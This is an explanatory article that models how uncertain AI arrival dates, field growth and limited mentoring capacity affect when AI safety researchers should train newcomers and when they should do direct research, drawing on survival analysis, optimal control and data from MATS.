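# How field growth and uncertain AI arrival shape the timing of AI safety effort

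## What do front-loaded, hump-shaped and rising effort mean?

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and preventing catastrophic failures. Much of it is preparation for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress. Research finished after transformative AI arrives may come too late to help. Each year, planners must decide whether an experienced researcher should work on safety problems or train people who will later do more research than the teacher could have done alone. Training is worthwhile only if transformative AI is far enough away, and nobody knows when it will arrive.

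Economists studied this kind of planning long before AI safety existed as a field. In *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) asked how an uncertain arrival date for a new technology affects how quickly people use up a natural resource. The philosopher Ord laid out the considerations for working earlier and for working later on existential risk in a July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*.

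One consideration, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

The other considerations favour acting early. Course setting means noticing that a movement is heading the wrong way and correcting it, which saves more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Growth is labour that produces more labour. Ord thought that movement building could grow by double-digit percentages a year until it had reached the people most easily interested, and that an hour spent on it early could well yield a hundred hours later. Serial depth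 means that some research has stages that must follow one another, so people hired in the final year cannot do it all in parallel. Ord was least certain of serial depth, since examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that the coming decade should lean towards course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more of the research on specific risks in the decades after. He guessed, without deriving either figure, that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth might have ten times as much. He supported some early research on specific risks, to learn whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive, but he valued it for its effect on growth and direction. He also warned that a movement that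 grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

The advice relied on forecasts made at the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. By March 2026, Ord put his median for transformative AI at 2038 in *Broad Timelines*, only twelve years away. A curator of the Effective Altruism Forum revived the 2014 essay, first published by the Global Priorities Project, and asked readers whether people had divided the intervening decade's effort well. The essay gave no formula for checking this, though Ord had said that quantitative models might bring big gains.

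### The chances of arrival

The planner does not know the date when transformative AI will arrive, which is called the arrival date, T. Its expected value is M. The arrival density, p, is the probability per year, seen from today, that AI arrives at a given date. The survival probability, S, is the chance that AI has not arrived by that date. The hazard, h, is the yearly chance of arrival given that AI has not yet arrived. Rodríguez shows in *Survival Models*, a chapter of Princeton course notes, that h equals p divided by S. Expected remaining time, m, is the average wait from a given date if AI has not arrived by then. Breheny, who teaches survival analysis at the University of Iowa, calculates m by adding up all the survival probabilities after that date (strictly, taking the area under their curve) and dividing by the survival probability at that date.

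Suppose, for example, that the hazard is 20 percent in the first year and rises by 20 percentage points each year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that AI can arrive only at the end of a year.

| Year | Hazard (h) | Survival at start of year (S) | Density (p) | Expected remaining time at start of year (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 2.51 years |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 32% | 1.89 years |
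| 3 | 60% | 48% | 28.8% | 1.48 years |
| 4 | 80% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 1.20 years |
| 5 | 100% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.00 year |

The hazard rises throughout the table, while the density peaks in year two and then falls. A planner who reaches year four without AI faces an 80 percent chance that it will arrive within twelve months. From year one, the chance that AI will arrive in year four is only 15 percent, because it will probably have come sooner. In continuous time, the density's proportional growth rate equals the hazard's proportional growth rate minus the hazard. If the hazard is 10 percent a year, it must be growing by more than 10 percent a year for the density to rise. If the hazard is constant, the density falls from the start, and M is 1/h.

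A real forecast shows the same gap between density and hazard. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gives AI a 28 percent chance of matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later still. Dividing each of the first three figures by the chance that such AI has not arrived before the term begins gives hazards of 28, 49 and 35 percent per term. The first hazard covers a shorter period because the current term had less than three years left. Between the next term and the one after it, the density falls by almost two thirds, while the hazard falls by little more than a quarter.

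Rodríguez points out that an event that may never happen has no mean waiting time, so the expected date M is undefined for anyone who gives AI a real chance of never arriving. A long tail also puts M well above the median. Ord's median for transformative AI is twelve years and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so his M must be above 16 years.

### Expected research at arrival

Let y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on stand for the research a plan yields in each year, provided AI has not arrived before that year begins. If AI arrives at the end of year one, the planner has y₁ in hand; if it arrives at the end of year two, y₁ + y₂. Weight each total by its probability and add them up. The output of year three enters only the totals for arrival in year three or later, and the probabilities of those arrivals add up to S₃. The same goes for every other year, so

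**expected research at arrival = S₁y₁ + S₂y₂ + S₃y₃ + …**

In continuous time, the sum becomes the area under the curve S(t) × y(t). Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, wrote the expected satisfaction of a person with an unknown lifespan the same way. Andrews and Vladimirsky (2013), in *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes*, showed that a planning problem with a fixed chance of ending at each step is equivalent to one that never ends but discounts the future. At a constant hazard of 10 percent a year, each year counts nine tenths as much as the year before, and the discount rate rises if the hazard does.

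Ord's 2026 essay gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value he would naively have given it. The same weighting reduces the advantage that nearsightedness gives to later research. Research planned for the median arrival date has an even chance of taking place, so it must be twice as useful as research done today to match its expected value. If waiting until then made research ten times as useful, which Ord thought plausible in 2014, the later research would still have five times the expected value.

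Suppose the planner has ten researchers who each produce one unit of research a year, and the arrival chances are those in the table. If they all do research from the start, expected research at arrival is 10 × 2.51, or 25.1 units. If they all spend year one training others, they produce no research that year, and the remaining weights add up to 1.51. The group must then have at least 16.6 people to catch up, so they need to train at least seven recruits. Even with seven, there is a 52 percent chance that AI arrives within two years, when the group will have done less research than if it had trained nobody. The identity ranks plans by their average result. It also assumes that units of research add up and that the plan does not change the arrival date, which would change the weights.

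Survival weights do not always favour early effort. Barro and Friedman's consumer can buy fair annuities, which make future consumption cheaper by exactly the chance of not living to enjoy it, so the best consumption plan is flat. A safety funder has no such market in practice. Money held back earns an ordinary return, with nothing extra if AI has not yet arrived, so the weights favour earlier spending.

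### The three profiles

A planned path is the effort scheduled for each date if AI has not arrived by then. A front-loaded path is highest at the start and then declines. A hump-shaped path rises to a peak and then declines, and a rising path increases until AI arrives.

Whether effort is front-loaded, hump-shaped or rising depends on what one measures. Field size, N, is the number of researchers able to do safety work or train others. They divide their time between direct research on safety problems and mentoring effort, which is time spent recruiting and training. The growth rate, g, is the yearly rate at which the field would grow if everyone mentored, and attrition, δ, is the share of researchers who leave each year. The next illustration assumes 100 researchers at the start, a g of 50 percent and no attrition, so each person-year of mentoring adds half a researcher, ready to work the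 following year.

| Year | Field size (N) | Share of time on mentoring | Mentoring effort (person-years) | Direct research (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 130 | 50% | 65 | 65 |
| 3 | 163 | 30% | 49 | 114 |
| 4 | 187 | 10% | 19 | 168 |
| 5 | 196 | 0% | 0 | 196 |

This single plan contains all three profiles. The share of time spent on mentoring is front-loaded, mentoring effort is hump-shaped, and both field size and direct research rise throughout. If the mentoring share in year two is lowered from 50 to 40 percent, mentoring effort also becomes front-loaded, at 60, 52, 47, 18 and 0 person-years, while research still rises. Spending may follow a different path, since salaries, training programmes and computing need not grow at the same rate.

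The same ambiguity appears in current work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan finds that when safety compute is taken from the customers' portion, it should usually be front-loaded, meaning that its ratio to customer compute falls over time. But the lab's total compute doubles every six months in the model's main scenario, so a constant 5 percent share for safety provides twice as much compute after half a year, and the amount can easily grow even while the share falls.

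A planned path also differs from a forecast. Under the arrival chances given earlier, the field has an 80 percent chance of reaching its mentoring peak in year two and a less than 4 percent chance of reaching year five. Multiplying each year's planned direct research by the probability of reaching that year gives expected values of 40, 52, 55, 32 and 8, so expected research is hump-shaped even though planned research rises. Conversely, if a field grows until AI arrives, we can't tell from its history alone whether the planners meant it to keep growing or had scheduled a later peak.

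Those five averages add up to 186 person-years of research. If all 100 people had done research from the first day, the expected total would have been 251, so the plan is a bad one for these arrival chances.

### What one more researcher is worth

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that finds the best path over time when today's choices affect the resources available tomorrow. Texas A&M University's *The intuition behind optimal control as explained by Dorfman (1969)* (2023) retraces the economist Robert Dorfman's account of it. He divides the time ahead into a short interval and everything after, and assumes the best possible choices in the later period, so only the present choice remains open. An activity should increase as long as the immediate gain from doing more exceeds the future loss from having a smaller stock of people or money. Applying this rule at every instant gives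 the whole path.

To compare the two sides, we need to know what the stock is worth. Its shadow value at a given date is how much one more unit of the stock at that date would increase the final result, which here is expected research at arrival. Border (2010), in *Introduction to Capital Theory*, stresses that this greatly simplifies the planner's problem, because the shadow value at each moment captures the entire trade-off between present and future.

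In the arrival table, an extra researcher who produces one unit a year and trains nobody has a shadow value equal to expected remaining time. This value is 2.51 units at the start of year one, and 1.89 at the start of year two if AI has not arrived. Viewed from year one, the 1.89 is worth only 1.51, because there is an 80 percent chance of reaching year two without AI. The drop from 2.51 to 1.51 equals the one unit of research done in year one, which illustrates Dorfman's point that a stock loses value as fast as it produces output. If each researcher also drew in newcomers at 10 percent a year without giving up any research time, the starting value would be 2.77.

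These values show why the mentoring plan is a mistake. A person-year of mentoring in year one gives up one unit of research and produces half a newcomer, worth half of 1.51, or 0.76. In year two the return falls to 0.44. Repeating this comparison each year as m shrinks shows when recruiting should end. A related comparison, between the hazard and the return on savings, shows when spending should peak.

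All these figures are calculated as if output were proportional to effort. In a crowded year, though, each extra person probably adds less. The returns exponent, η, accounts for this. It is a number between 0 and 1, and effort x produces x to the power η of research per year. With η at 0.5, doubling the effort raises output by only 41 percent. The same total effort therefore produces less research when it is bunched into a few late years, which captures part of Ord's worry about serial depth. Money grows at its own rate, r, which is the yearly return if a funder invests all of it.

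Barro and Friedman also considered a person who buys education once, at the start of a life of unknown length. The person does best to buy education until the last unit raises yearly income by one divided by the expected length of life. If people knew how long they would live, their expected lifetime wealth would be higher, because each could match schooling to the years available. A safety planner cannot match training to the time available, and has to decide how long to keep training people based only on the expected remaining time.

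## How long should researchers train others before turning to research?

The simplest model of this decision has one kind of person and one choice. At each date a share u of the field mentors, and everyone else does direct research:

**growth of the field: dN/dt = g × u × N**

**research per year: (1 − u) × N**

Here dN/dt is the yearly rate at which the field size N changes. If a field of 100 researchers has a growth rate g of 25 percent and spends 40 percent of its time mentoring, it adds people at a rate of 10 a year and produces 60 units of research a year. The planner chooses u at every date to maximise expected research at arrival.

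The model generously assumes that newcomers are as good as their teachers from the first day, nobody leaves, recruits never run out, and doubling the effort doubles the research. The next section adds training delays, along with mentoring capacity. Newcomers also start mentoring at once, so growth compounds continuously. At 25 percent a year, the field grows to 4.5 times its size in six years, compared with 3.8 times under yearly compounding.

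### The rule

Suppose one researcher mentors for a short time, giving up one unit of research per year. Mentoring produces newcomers at the rate g, and a newcomer who only does research has a shadow value of m units. So each unit of research given up returns g × m units later.

If g × m is above 1, the researcher should mentor. The case for recruiting is even stronger if the newcomer has something better to do than research, such as mentoring others.

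If g × m is below 1, the answer depends on what m will do next. When m keeps shrinking, mentoring will never pay again, so research really is the best use of a newcomer's time and the newcomer is worth exactly m. Recruiting should stop for good. When m can grow again, the newcomer might be worth more than m as a future mentor, and a field that has stopped recruiting may have reason to restart. This can happen in practice. The hazards in Kokotajlo's forecast fall after the next presidential term, and a planner who got through a dangerous period without AI could reasonably expect a longer wait than before. For a hazard that only rises, the rule is simple:

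**recruit while g × m > 1, then do research until AI arrives**

Everyone mentors until the switch, and nobody does afterward. This follows from the assumption that output is proportional to effort. If the first hour of mentoring is worth more than an hour of research, so is the last, and each hour spent on research instead lowers the expected total. The *Lecture Note for Bounded Controls in Continuous-Time and Control of Several Variables* (2026) states the general result using a switching function, which is the gain from raising the control (here u) slightly. The control should be at its upper limit when this function is positive and at its lower limit when it is negative. If the function stays at zero for a while, this test can't determine the control.

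The rule doesn't depend on the size of the field, so ten researchers and ten thousand should switch to research on the same date. This seems to conflict with *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which concluded that growth is a key consideration for young movements, while mature ones usually do better with direct work. The two are consistent if g falls as a movement runs out of people to recruit. A mature movement then has a low g, and g × m drops below 1 even if AI is far away.

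Cotton-Barratt also argued that direct work helps a movement grow, because it shows commitment and demonstrates that useful work is possible. The model leaves this out, which makes mentoring look better than it is. It should credit mentoring only with the growth it adds beyond what research would have attracted.

### When the arrival date is known

Suppose AI will certainly arrive in 10 years and g is 25 percent. Under the rule, researchers stop recruiting when the remaining time falls to 1/g, or four years, which happens at year 6. By then there are 4.5 researchers for each initial one, and together they produce about 18 person-years of research in the last four years. Without any recruiting, each initial researcher would have produced 10 person-years.

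In *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, Calogero (2020) solves the same problem for a factory that can either sell its output or reinvest it in capacity. At full reinvestment, capacity grows at a rate of 1, so the owner should reinvest everything until one unit of time before the end and then sell everything. If the whole period is no longer than one unit, the owner should never reinvest. Similarly, researchers in a field that can grow by 25 percent a year have no reason to recruit if AI is certain to arrive within four years.

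The order of mentoring and research matters a great deal. The best plan spends the first six of the ten years entirely on mentoring. A field that instead spends 60 percent of its time on mentoring throughout the ten years reaches the same final size, but it produces only 9.3 person-years of research per initial researcher, less than a field that never recruits. Doing research early leaves it with fewer people who can recruit others, and the last people it trains have hardly any time to do research.

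The exact date of the switch matters much less. Switching a year early, at year 5, gives 17.5 person-years, and switching a year late, at year 7, gives 17.3, both less than 4 percent below the maximum. But switching three years late reduces the result to 9.5 person-years.

The known-date case also lets us check Ord's guess that an hour spent on growth might yield a hundred hours later. An hour of mentoring at the start yields research hours equal to the factor by which the field grows before the switch, which is 4.5 in this example. To yield a hundred hours, the field would have to grow a hundredfold before the switch. With the 25 to 35 years that Ord had in mind in 2014, this takes steady growth of about 16 to 22 percent a year. That rate fits the double-digit growth he expected, but it would have to last for decades, and he expected it to continue only until the movement had reached the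 people most easily interested.

If research itself attracts some newcomers, as Cotton-Barratt suggested, researchers should switch from mentoring to research earlier. For example, if the field grows by 10 percent a year when everyone does research and 25 percent when everyone mentors, mentoring adds only 15 percentage points of growth, and the switch should come at about year 4.9.

### A constant hazard

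Now suppose that the date is unknown and the hazard stays at 10 percent a year. The expected remaining time again starts at 10 years, but it never shrinks. If AI has not arrived after 40 years, the expected remaining time is still 10 years. With g at 25 percent, g × m stays at 2.5, so the time to stop recruiting never comes.

A field that recruits for s years and then switches to research can expect to do 10 × e^((g − h)s) person-years of research per initial researcher. The chance of reaching the switch falls at the rate h, but the number of people available to do research grows faster, at the rate g. Recruiting for 20 years gives an expected 201 person-years, and recruiting for 40 years gives more than 4,000. Switching later always gives a higher expected total, but a field that never switches does no research, so there is no best plan.

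The 40-year plan shows why these averages are so large. AI has a 98 percent chance of arriving before any research begins, but in the other 2 percent of cases, a field that started with 100 people has grown to 2.2 million. This is no reason for a real field to recruit forever. Some assumption in the model must be unrealistic, and the obvious candidate is the endless supply of recruits.

If the field can't grow beyond ten times its initial size, it recruits at full speed for 9.2 years, reaches the limit and then turns to research. The expected result is about 40 person-years per initial researcher. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) finds the same pattern in an economy with limited resources, where a very patient planner invests until capital reaches its maximum and then keeps consumption steady, while an extremely impatient planner does not invest at all.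 Impatience has a similar effect to the hazard because both reduce the weight of later years.

When g is below h, no limit is needed. Each year of recruiting grows the field by less than the hazard reduces the chance of using it, so research should start at once. With g at 8 percent and the hazard at 10 percent, recruiting for one year first lowers expected research from 10 to 9.8.

If g equals h exactly, all plans that stop recruiting at some date give the same expected result, and the switching function is zero throughout. Any latest possible date for AI's arrival breaks this tie in favour of research, because it makes the expected remaining time shorter than 1/h. Vu, Kaya and Nguyen (2023) settled a similar borderline case in economics in *Solution to an Open Question about Optimal Economic Growth Models*. They proved that an economy whose productivity exactly equals the sum of labour-force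 growth and the interest rate should follow the same policy as a less productive one.

### A rising hazard

A hazard that rises over time removes the breakdown even without a limit on recruits, because the expected remaining time, m, shrinks. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 1.57 percentage points each year, the expected arrival date is still 10 years from the start. With g at 25 percent, recruiting should stop when m has fallen to four years, near year 12.5.

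The table compares that plan with others that stop earlier or later. All of them do no research before the switch.

| Recruiting stops at | Field size, as a multiple of the first | Chance that AI arrives before any research | Expected research per initial researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| Year 6 | 4.5 | 25% | 20.3 |
| Year 9 | 9.5 | 47% | 24.6 |
| Year 12.5 | 22.8 | 71% | 26.7 |
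| Year 15 | 42.5 | 83% | 25.6 |

The plan that maximizes expected research leaves a 71 percent chance of having no safety research when AI arrives. Few planners would accept that risk, and they can reduce it by stopping training earlier. Stopping at year 9 lowers expected research by only 8 percent and cuts the chance of having none to 47 percent. Stopping at year 6 lowers expected research by about a quarter and cuts that chance to 25 percent. The objective doesn't reflect this benefit because it weights every unit of research equally. A later section covers the case where the first results matter most.

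Uncertainty about the date makes the field recruit for twice as long, even though AI might arrive early, because the expected arrival date moves later as years pass without AI. If AI has not arrived by year 6, the earlier dates are ruled out, and the average of the remaining dates is year 12 with this hazard. The planner then has six years left on average, while a planner who knew that AI would arrive in year 10 would have four.

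This holds for any forecast with a finite average. Ruling out the earliest dates can't make the average of the remaining dates earlier, so the expected remaining time is at least M minus the years already gone. In this model, uncertainty can delay the switch but can't bring it forward.

A different forecast with the same average gives nearly the same answer. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 years, the expected time until it arrives is half of what remains of the 20 years. Recruiting should therefore stop in year 12, when 2/g, or eight years, remain. Calogero obtains the factor of two in a model of an economy with one sector for investment goods and one for consumption goods. *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues, 2022) obtains it for plants that can grow leaves or make seeds and whose season may end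 at any time.

The average also depends heavily on cases where AI arrives late. Under the rising hazard, there is only a 4 percent chance that AI takes more than 20 years, but these cases supply 38 percent of the best plan's expected research, because by then the field is very large and has had years to work. Anyone who doubts that a safety field could become 23 times as large and still find useful work for everyone has reason to discount this part of the result, and with it much of the case for recruiting past year 6.

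Better forecasts would greatly increase expected research in this model. If the planner knew the arrival date from the start and timed the switch from training to research accordingly, expected research would be about 54 person-years per initial researcher, about twice the 26.7 under the best plan without that knowledge.

The growth rate has an even stronger effect on the switch than the uncertainty does:

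| Growth rate (g) | Switch if AI arrives in exactly 10 years | Switch under the rising hazard | Chance that AI has arrived by the later switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Year 3.3 | Year 4.6 | 15% |
| 20% | Year 5 | Year 8.7 | 45% |
| 25% | Year 6 | Year 12.5 | 71% |
| 50% | Year 8 | Year 30 | 99.9% |

The last row is unrealistic because it requires the field to sustain 50 percent growth for 30 years, which would multiply its size more than three million times. A rising hazard guarantees that a best plan exists, but that plan may fall far outside the range where constant growth is a reasonable assumption. At 15 percent growth, the field only doubles before the switch, so the advice is much easier to believe.

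### Diminishing returns to each year's effort

The all-or-nothing plans depend on the assumption that a field's hundredth researcher adds as much in a given year as its first. If the returns exponent η is 0.5 instead, research per year is the square root of the effort. The first few researchers are then very productive, so a field that does no research gives up a lot. A huge research push in the last few years is also worth far less than it would be if every researcher added the same amount.

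The best plan now spreads research over the years, and its growth follows from a simple comparison. If the field moves a little effort from research to mentoring this year, it can have that effort back next year with growth of g on top. But there is a chance h that AI will arrive in the meantime. For the planner to be indifferent between the two years, the value of an extra researcher's work must fall at a rate of g − h. With returns exponent η, this happens when research effort grows at

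**(g − h) / (1 − η)**

per year. At the start of the rising-hazard example, this is 50 percent a year. It is 31 percent at year 6 and 11 percent at year 12.5.

This formula fixes the shape of the research path, and the starting level has to be such that research takes up the whole field just as recruiting stops. For a field of 100 people with g at 25 percent, this gives:

| Year | Chance that AI has not arrived | Field size (N) | Direct research (person-years per year) | Mentoring effort (person-years per year) |
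|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 11 | 89 |
| 3 | 93% | 186 | 44 | 142 |
| 6 | 75% | 308 | 130 | 178 |
| 9 | 53% | 436 | 288 | 148 |
| 12.5 and later | 29% and falling | 508 | 508 | 0 |

Research starts at about 11 percent of labour, rises smoothly and levels off at year 12.5, when the field is about five times its initial size. Recruitment ends at the same time as before. After that, research effort stays constant, so an extra researcher is equally productive in every later year, and the comparison again depends only on g × m.

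Diminishing returns make recruiting much less valuable. When output was proportional to effort, the best plan gave 167 percent more expected research than never recruiting. With diminishing returns, the best plan gives only 18 percent more. The old plan of recruiting until year 12.5 and only then starting research would now give 44 percent less than never recruiting. But the new best plan is also much less risky. If AI arrives at year 6, the field will already have produced about 70 percent of what it would have produced with everyone on research from the start.

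The plan is sensitive to the returns exponent η, which is hard to measure. At 0.3, research starts at 24 percent of labour and the field grows to 3.7 times its initial size. At 0.8, research starts at less than a tenth of one percent and the field grows to 11 times its initial size, so the plan looks much like the all-or-nothing one. Recruiting stops at year 12.5 in every case. A planner who is confident about g and the hazard but not about η can therefore tell when to stop recruiting, but not how much research to do until then.

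Under a constant hazard h, diminishing returns also allow a best plan to exist when the growth rate g is somewhat above h, as long as η × g is less than h. If η is 0.5, h is 10 percent and g is 15 percent, a third of the field should do research at all times, and both the field and its research should grow by 10 percent a year until AI arrives. If g is 25 percent, η × g exceeds h and there is still no best plan, so the assumption of easy, unlimited growth under a constant hazard remains unrealistic.

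### The paths of mentoring and research

In the five-row plan above, the share of time spent on mentoring starts at 89 percent and falls from then on to zero. Total mentoring effort still rises for about the first six years, because the field grows faster than the share shrinks, and then declines.

Slower growth removes the hump in mentoring effort. With g at 15 percent and the other figures unchanged, research starts at 43 percent of labour, and mentoring effort falls from the first day until recruiting ends at year 4.6. The field grows by only 24 percent, and expected research is only about 1 percent higher than with no recruiting.

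Direct research rises in both cases and then stays level. It can't fall before the switch as long as the hazard h keeps rising. A rising hazard makes the expected remaining time shorter than 1/h. At the switch that time equals 1/g, so h is still below g and the formula for research growth is still positive. After the switch, everyone does research and nobody has a reason to stop. Spending can peak and decline in cases where research effort does not, because money is gone once a funder spends it, while a researcher who works this year can work again next year.

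If researchers leave the field, research falls once recruiting stops. Suppose 5 percent leave each year, g is 25 percent and η is 0.5. Newcomers are worth less because some will leave before AI arrives, so recruiting should stop at about year 10.9 instead of 12.5. After that, the field and its research shrink by 5 percent a year. Replacing those who leave would not help, even though AI could arrive at any moment, because a replacement would on average do too little research to make up for the mentor's time.

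## How does limited mentoring capacity shape the ramp-up?

So far we have taken the growth rate g as given and assumed that newcomers can do research and mentor from their first day. In practice, newcomers need years of supervision, and an experienced researcher can supervise only a few at a time. This limits how fast a field can grow, however much money it has, and delays the benefits of recruiting.

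### Trainees and mentors

Split the field into trainees, J, and experienced researchers, E. Each experienced researcher takes on b trainees a year. Trainees mature at the rate μ, so training takes 1/μ years on average, and experienced people leave at the rate δ:

**growth in trainees: dJ/dt = bE − μJ**

**growth in experienced researchers: dE/dt = μJ − δE**

Splitting a scientific workforce this way is an old idea. *Some Aspects of the Allocation of Scientific Effort Between Teaching and Research* (Intriligator and Smith, 1966) studied how to divide new scientists between research and teaching, which produces more scientists. *On One Aspect of Science Policy Based on An Uncertain Model* (Lee and Leitmann, 1997) adapted the problem for a planner who wants to reach a target number of scientists but knows only roughly how many each teacher produces and how many leave. New scientists start work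 at once in the 1997 equations, while the model here adds a training period.

After a few years, J and E settle into a fixed ratio and grow at the same rate, ρ. The two equations then become (ρ + μ)J = bE and (ρ + δ)E = μJ. Multiplying them together and cancelling J and E gives

**(ρ + μ)(ρ + δ) = μb**

Suppose training takes three years and 5 percent of experienced researchers leave the field each year. If each experienced researcher takes on one trainee every two years (b = 0.5), the field grows by 24 percent a year and doubles in 2.9 years. With one trainee a year (b = 1), it grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in 1.7 years. If training took no time, b = 0.5 would give 45 percent growth, so three years of training cuts the growth rate by almost half.

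The next table changes one number at a time, starting from b = 0.5.

| Change | Steady growth rate (ρ) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.0% |
| Twice as many trainees per mentor | 40.3% |
| Half the training time | 29.6% |
| Half the attrition | 25.7% |
| No attrition at all | 27.4% |

The number of trainees per mentor, b, affects growth the most. For any figures under which the field grows, a small percentage increase in b adds more to growth than the same percentage increase in μ or cut in δ.

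The field also takes years to reach its steady growth rate. A field that starts with 100 experienced researchers and no trainees has only 102 after one year, 117 after two and 222 after five. If it had grown by 24 percent a year from the first day, it would have 333 after five years.

### How many trainees can a mentor take on?

Universities give a rough idea of b. *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (2013) reports that a US engineering professor graduates 7.8 PhDs over a career. The average career in the model lasts 20 years at 5 percent attrition, so 7.8 graduates per career gives a b of 0.39, and the field would grow about 20 percent a year if every graduate stayed. Universities have enough mentors, but most graduates can't stay in academia because there are too few jobs, and only one of the 7.8 can take over the professor's post.

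AI safety seems to have many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Hiring managers, research leads and funders described this shortage to John Teichman of MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, when he interviewed 23 of them in the last quarter of 2025. Even when an organisation has the money, each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality drops.

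Organisations respond by hiring very selectively. They look for people who need little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. This protects their current research but leaves the training to someone else. If every employer does the same, b stays low across the field. Internal headcount rules also stopped some larger organisations from hiring, even when they had room for more people.

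The organisations also expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and research taste, judgment and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. Interviewees said that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code, whereas senior engineers notice the problems. Someone who starts a three-year training period now will finish during that change. If newcomers need twice as long to become useful, growth at b = 0.5 falls from 24 to 19 percent a year.

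Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The interviews do not estimate b, include few people in governance, and cover organisations that MATS chose from its own knowledge of the field. MATS also has a stake in the diagnosis because it runs a training programme. It had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on talent needs had held up.

MATS's winter 2024–25 programme was limited more by places than by the number of willing mentors. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, while the programme expected to take only 80. But willing mentors are not necessarily skilled, and MATS turned down many of them after advisers had rated them. A ten-week fellowship also requires much less of a mentor than years of supervision.

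By summer 2026, MATS (2026) had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort, and it is moving to three cohorts a year. If each cohort lasts ten weeks and the same mentors take part every time, a mentor averages 0.7 fellows at a time over the year. The model with b = 0.5 has 0.87 trainees for each experienced researcher. This is demanding but not absurd, since it requires the average experienced researcher, including those who never mentor, to take on slightly more trainees than these volunteer mentors do.

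Counting every fellowship graduate as a new experienced researcher would greatly overstate b, because a fellowship is only the start of training. MATS's *Summer 2026* offers the more promising fellows a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and even after that most will need a job with a supervisor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship graduates in 2026, about two for each of the thousand or so people whom 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts as working full-time on AI risk in 2025. If all the graduates became experienced researchers, b would be at least 2 and the field would grow by more than 60 percent a year.

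Since b has the largest effect on growth, a planner should look for ways to raise it, such as relieving mentors of work that others can do. MATS found that mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss technical work with fellows, so it hired staff to give fellows other kinds of support. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that a good research manager does not have to be a great researcher, so the field could find some of the supervisors it lacks outside the small group of senior scientists.

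### The last useful recruiting date

Suppose training takes L years and uses c researcher-years of mentors' time. If AI will certainly arrive in R years, a trainee who starts today does research for R − L years. Training pays only if R − L is greater than c, so recruiting should stop when

**time left = L + c**

If training takes three years and mentoring takes half a researcher-year, the last useful recruiting date is 3.5 years before AI arrives. Someone recruited on that date finishes training six months before arrival, which is too late to train anyone else, so there is no later generation to include in the calculation. The basic recruiting rule is the case where training takes no time and each newcomer requires 1/g researcher-years.

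According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If a fifth of trainees leave when training ends, the last date for worthwhile recruiting moves only slightly, to 3.6 years before arrival. Trainees' research output during training matters more. If they produce half as much as an experienced person, they make up for the half researcher-year of mentoring within a year, so recruiting is worthwhile until one year before arrival.

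The steady-growth formula is a poor guide to this last date because it assumes that trainees mature at a constant rate, so a few become experienced within months. The formula would put the date only 1.9 years before arrival. Assuming a fixed training time is safer for a decision made so close to arrival.

When the arrival date is uncertain, the trainee must first finish before AI arrives. Recruiting pays while

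**(chance that AI takes longer than L years) × (expected remaining time after training) > c**

A trainee who needs three years of training can do research only in years four and five. In the five-year table of arrival chances from the first section, the chances of reaching those years are 19.2 and 3.8 percent, so the expected gain is 0.23 units of research. Training is therefore a mistake if it takes more than about a quarter of a researcher-year from mentors, even though the expected remaining time at the start, 2.5 years, seems like plenty for training that takes little of mentors' time.

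A longer forecast gives a very different answer. The next table uses the rising hazard from the previous section, whose expected arrival date is also ten years away, and assumes training takes three years.

| Mentor time per trainee (researcher-years) | Last recruiting date if AI arrives in exactly 10 years | Last recruiting date under the rising hazard | Chance that AI has arrived by the later date |
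|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Year 6.5 | Year 27.5 | 99.7% |
| 1 | Year 6 | Year 19 | 94% |
| 2 | Year 5 | Year 11.3 | 63% |
| 4 | Year 3 | Year 4.7 | 16% |

The bottom row has the same mentoring burden as a growth rate of 25 percent in the simpler model, where recruiting stopped at year 12.5. The three-year wait alone brings that date forward to year 4.7. In the top row, training takes so little mentoring that the planner will almost certainly never reach the stopping date.

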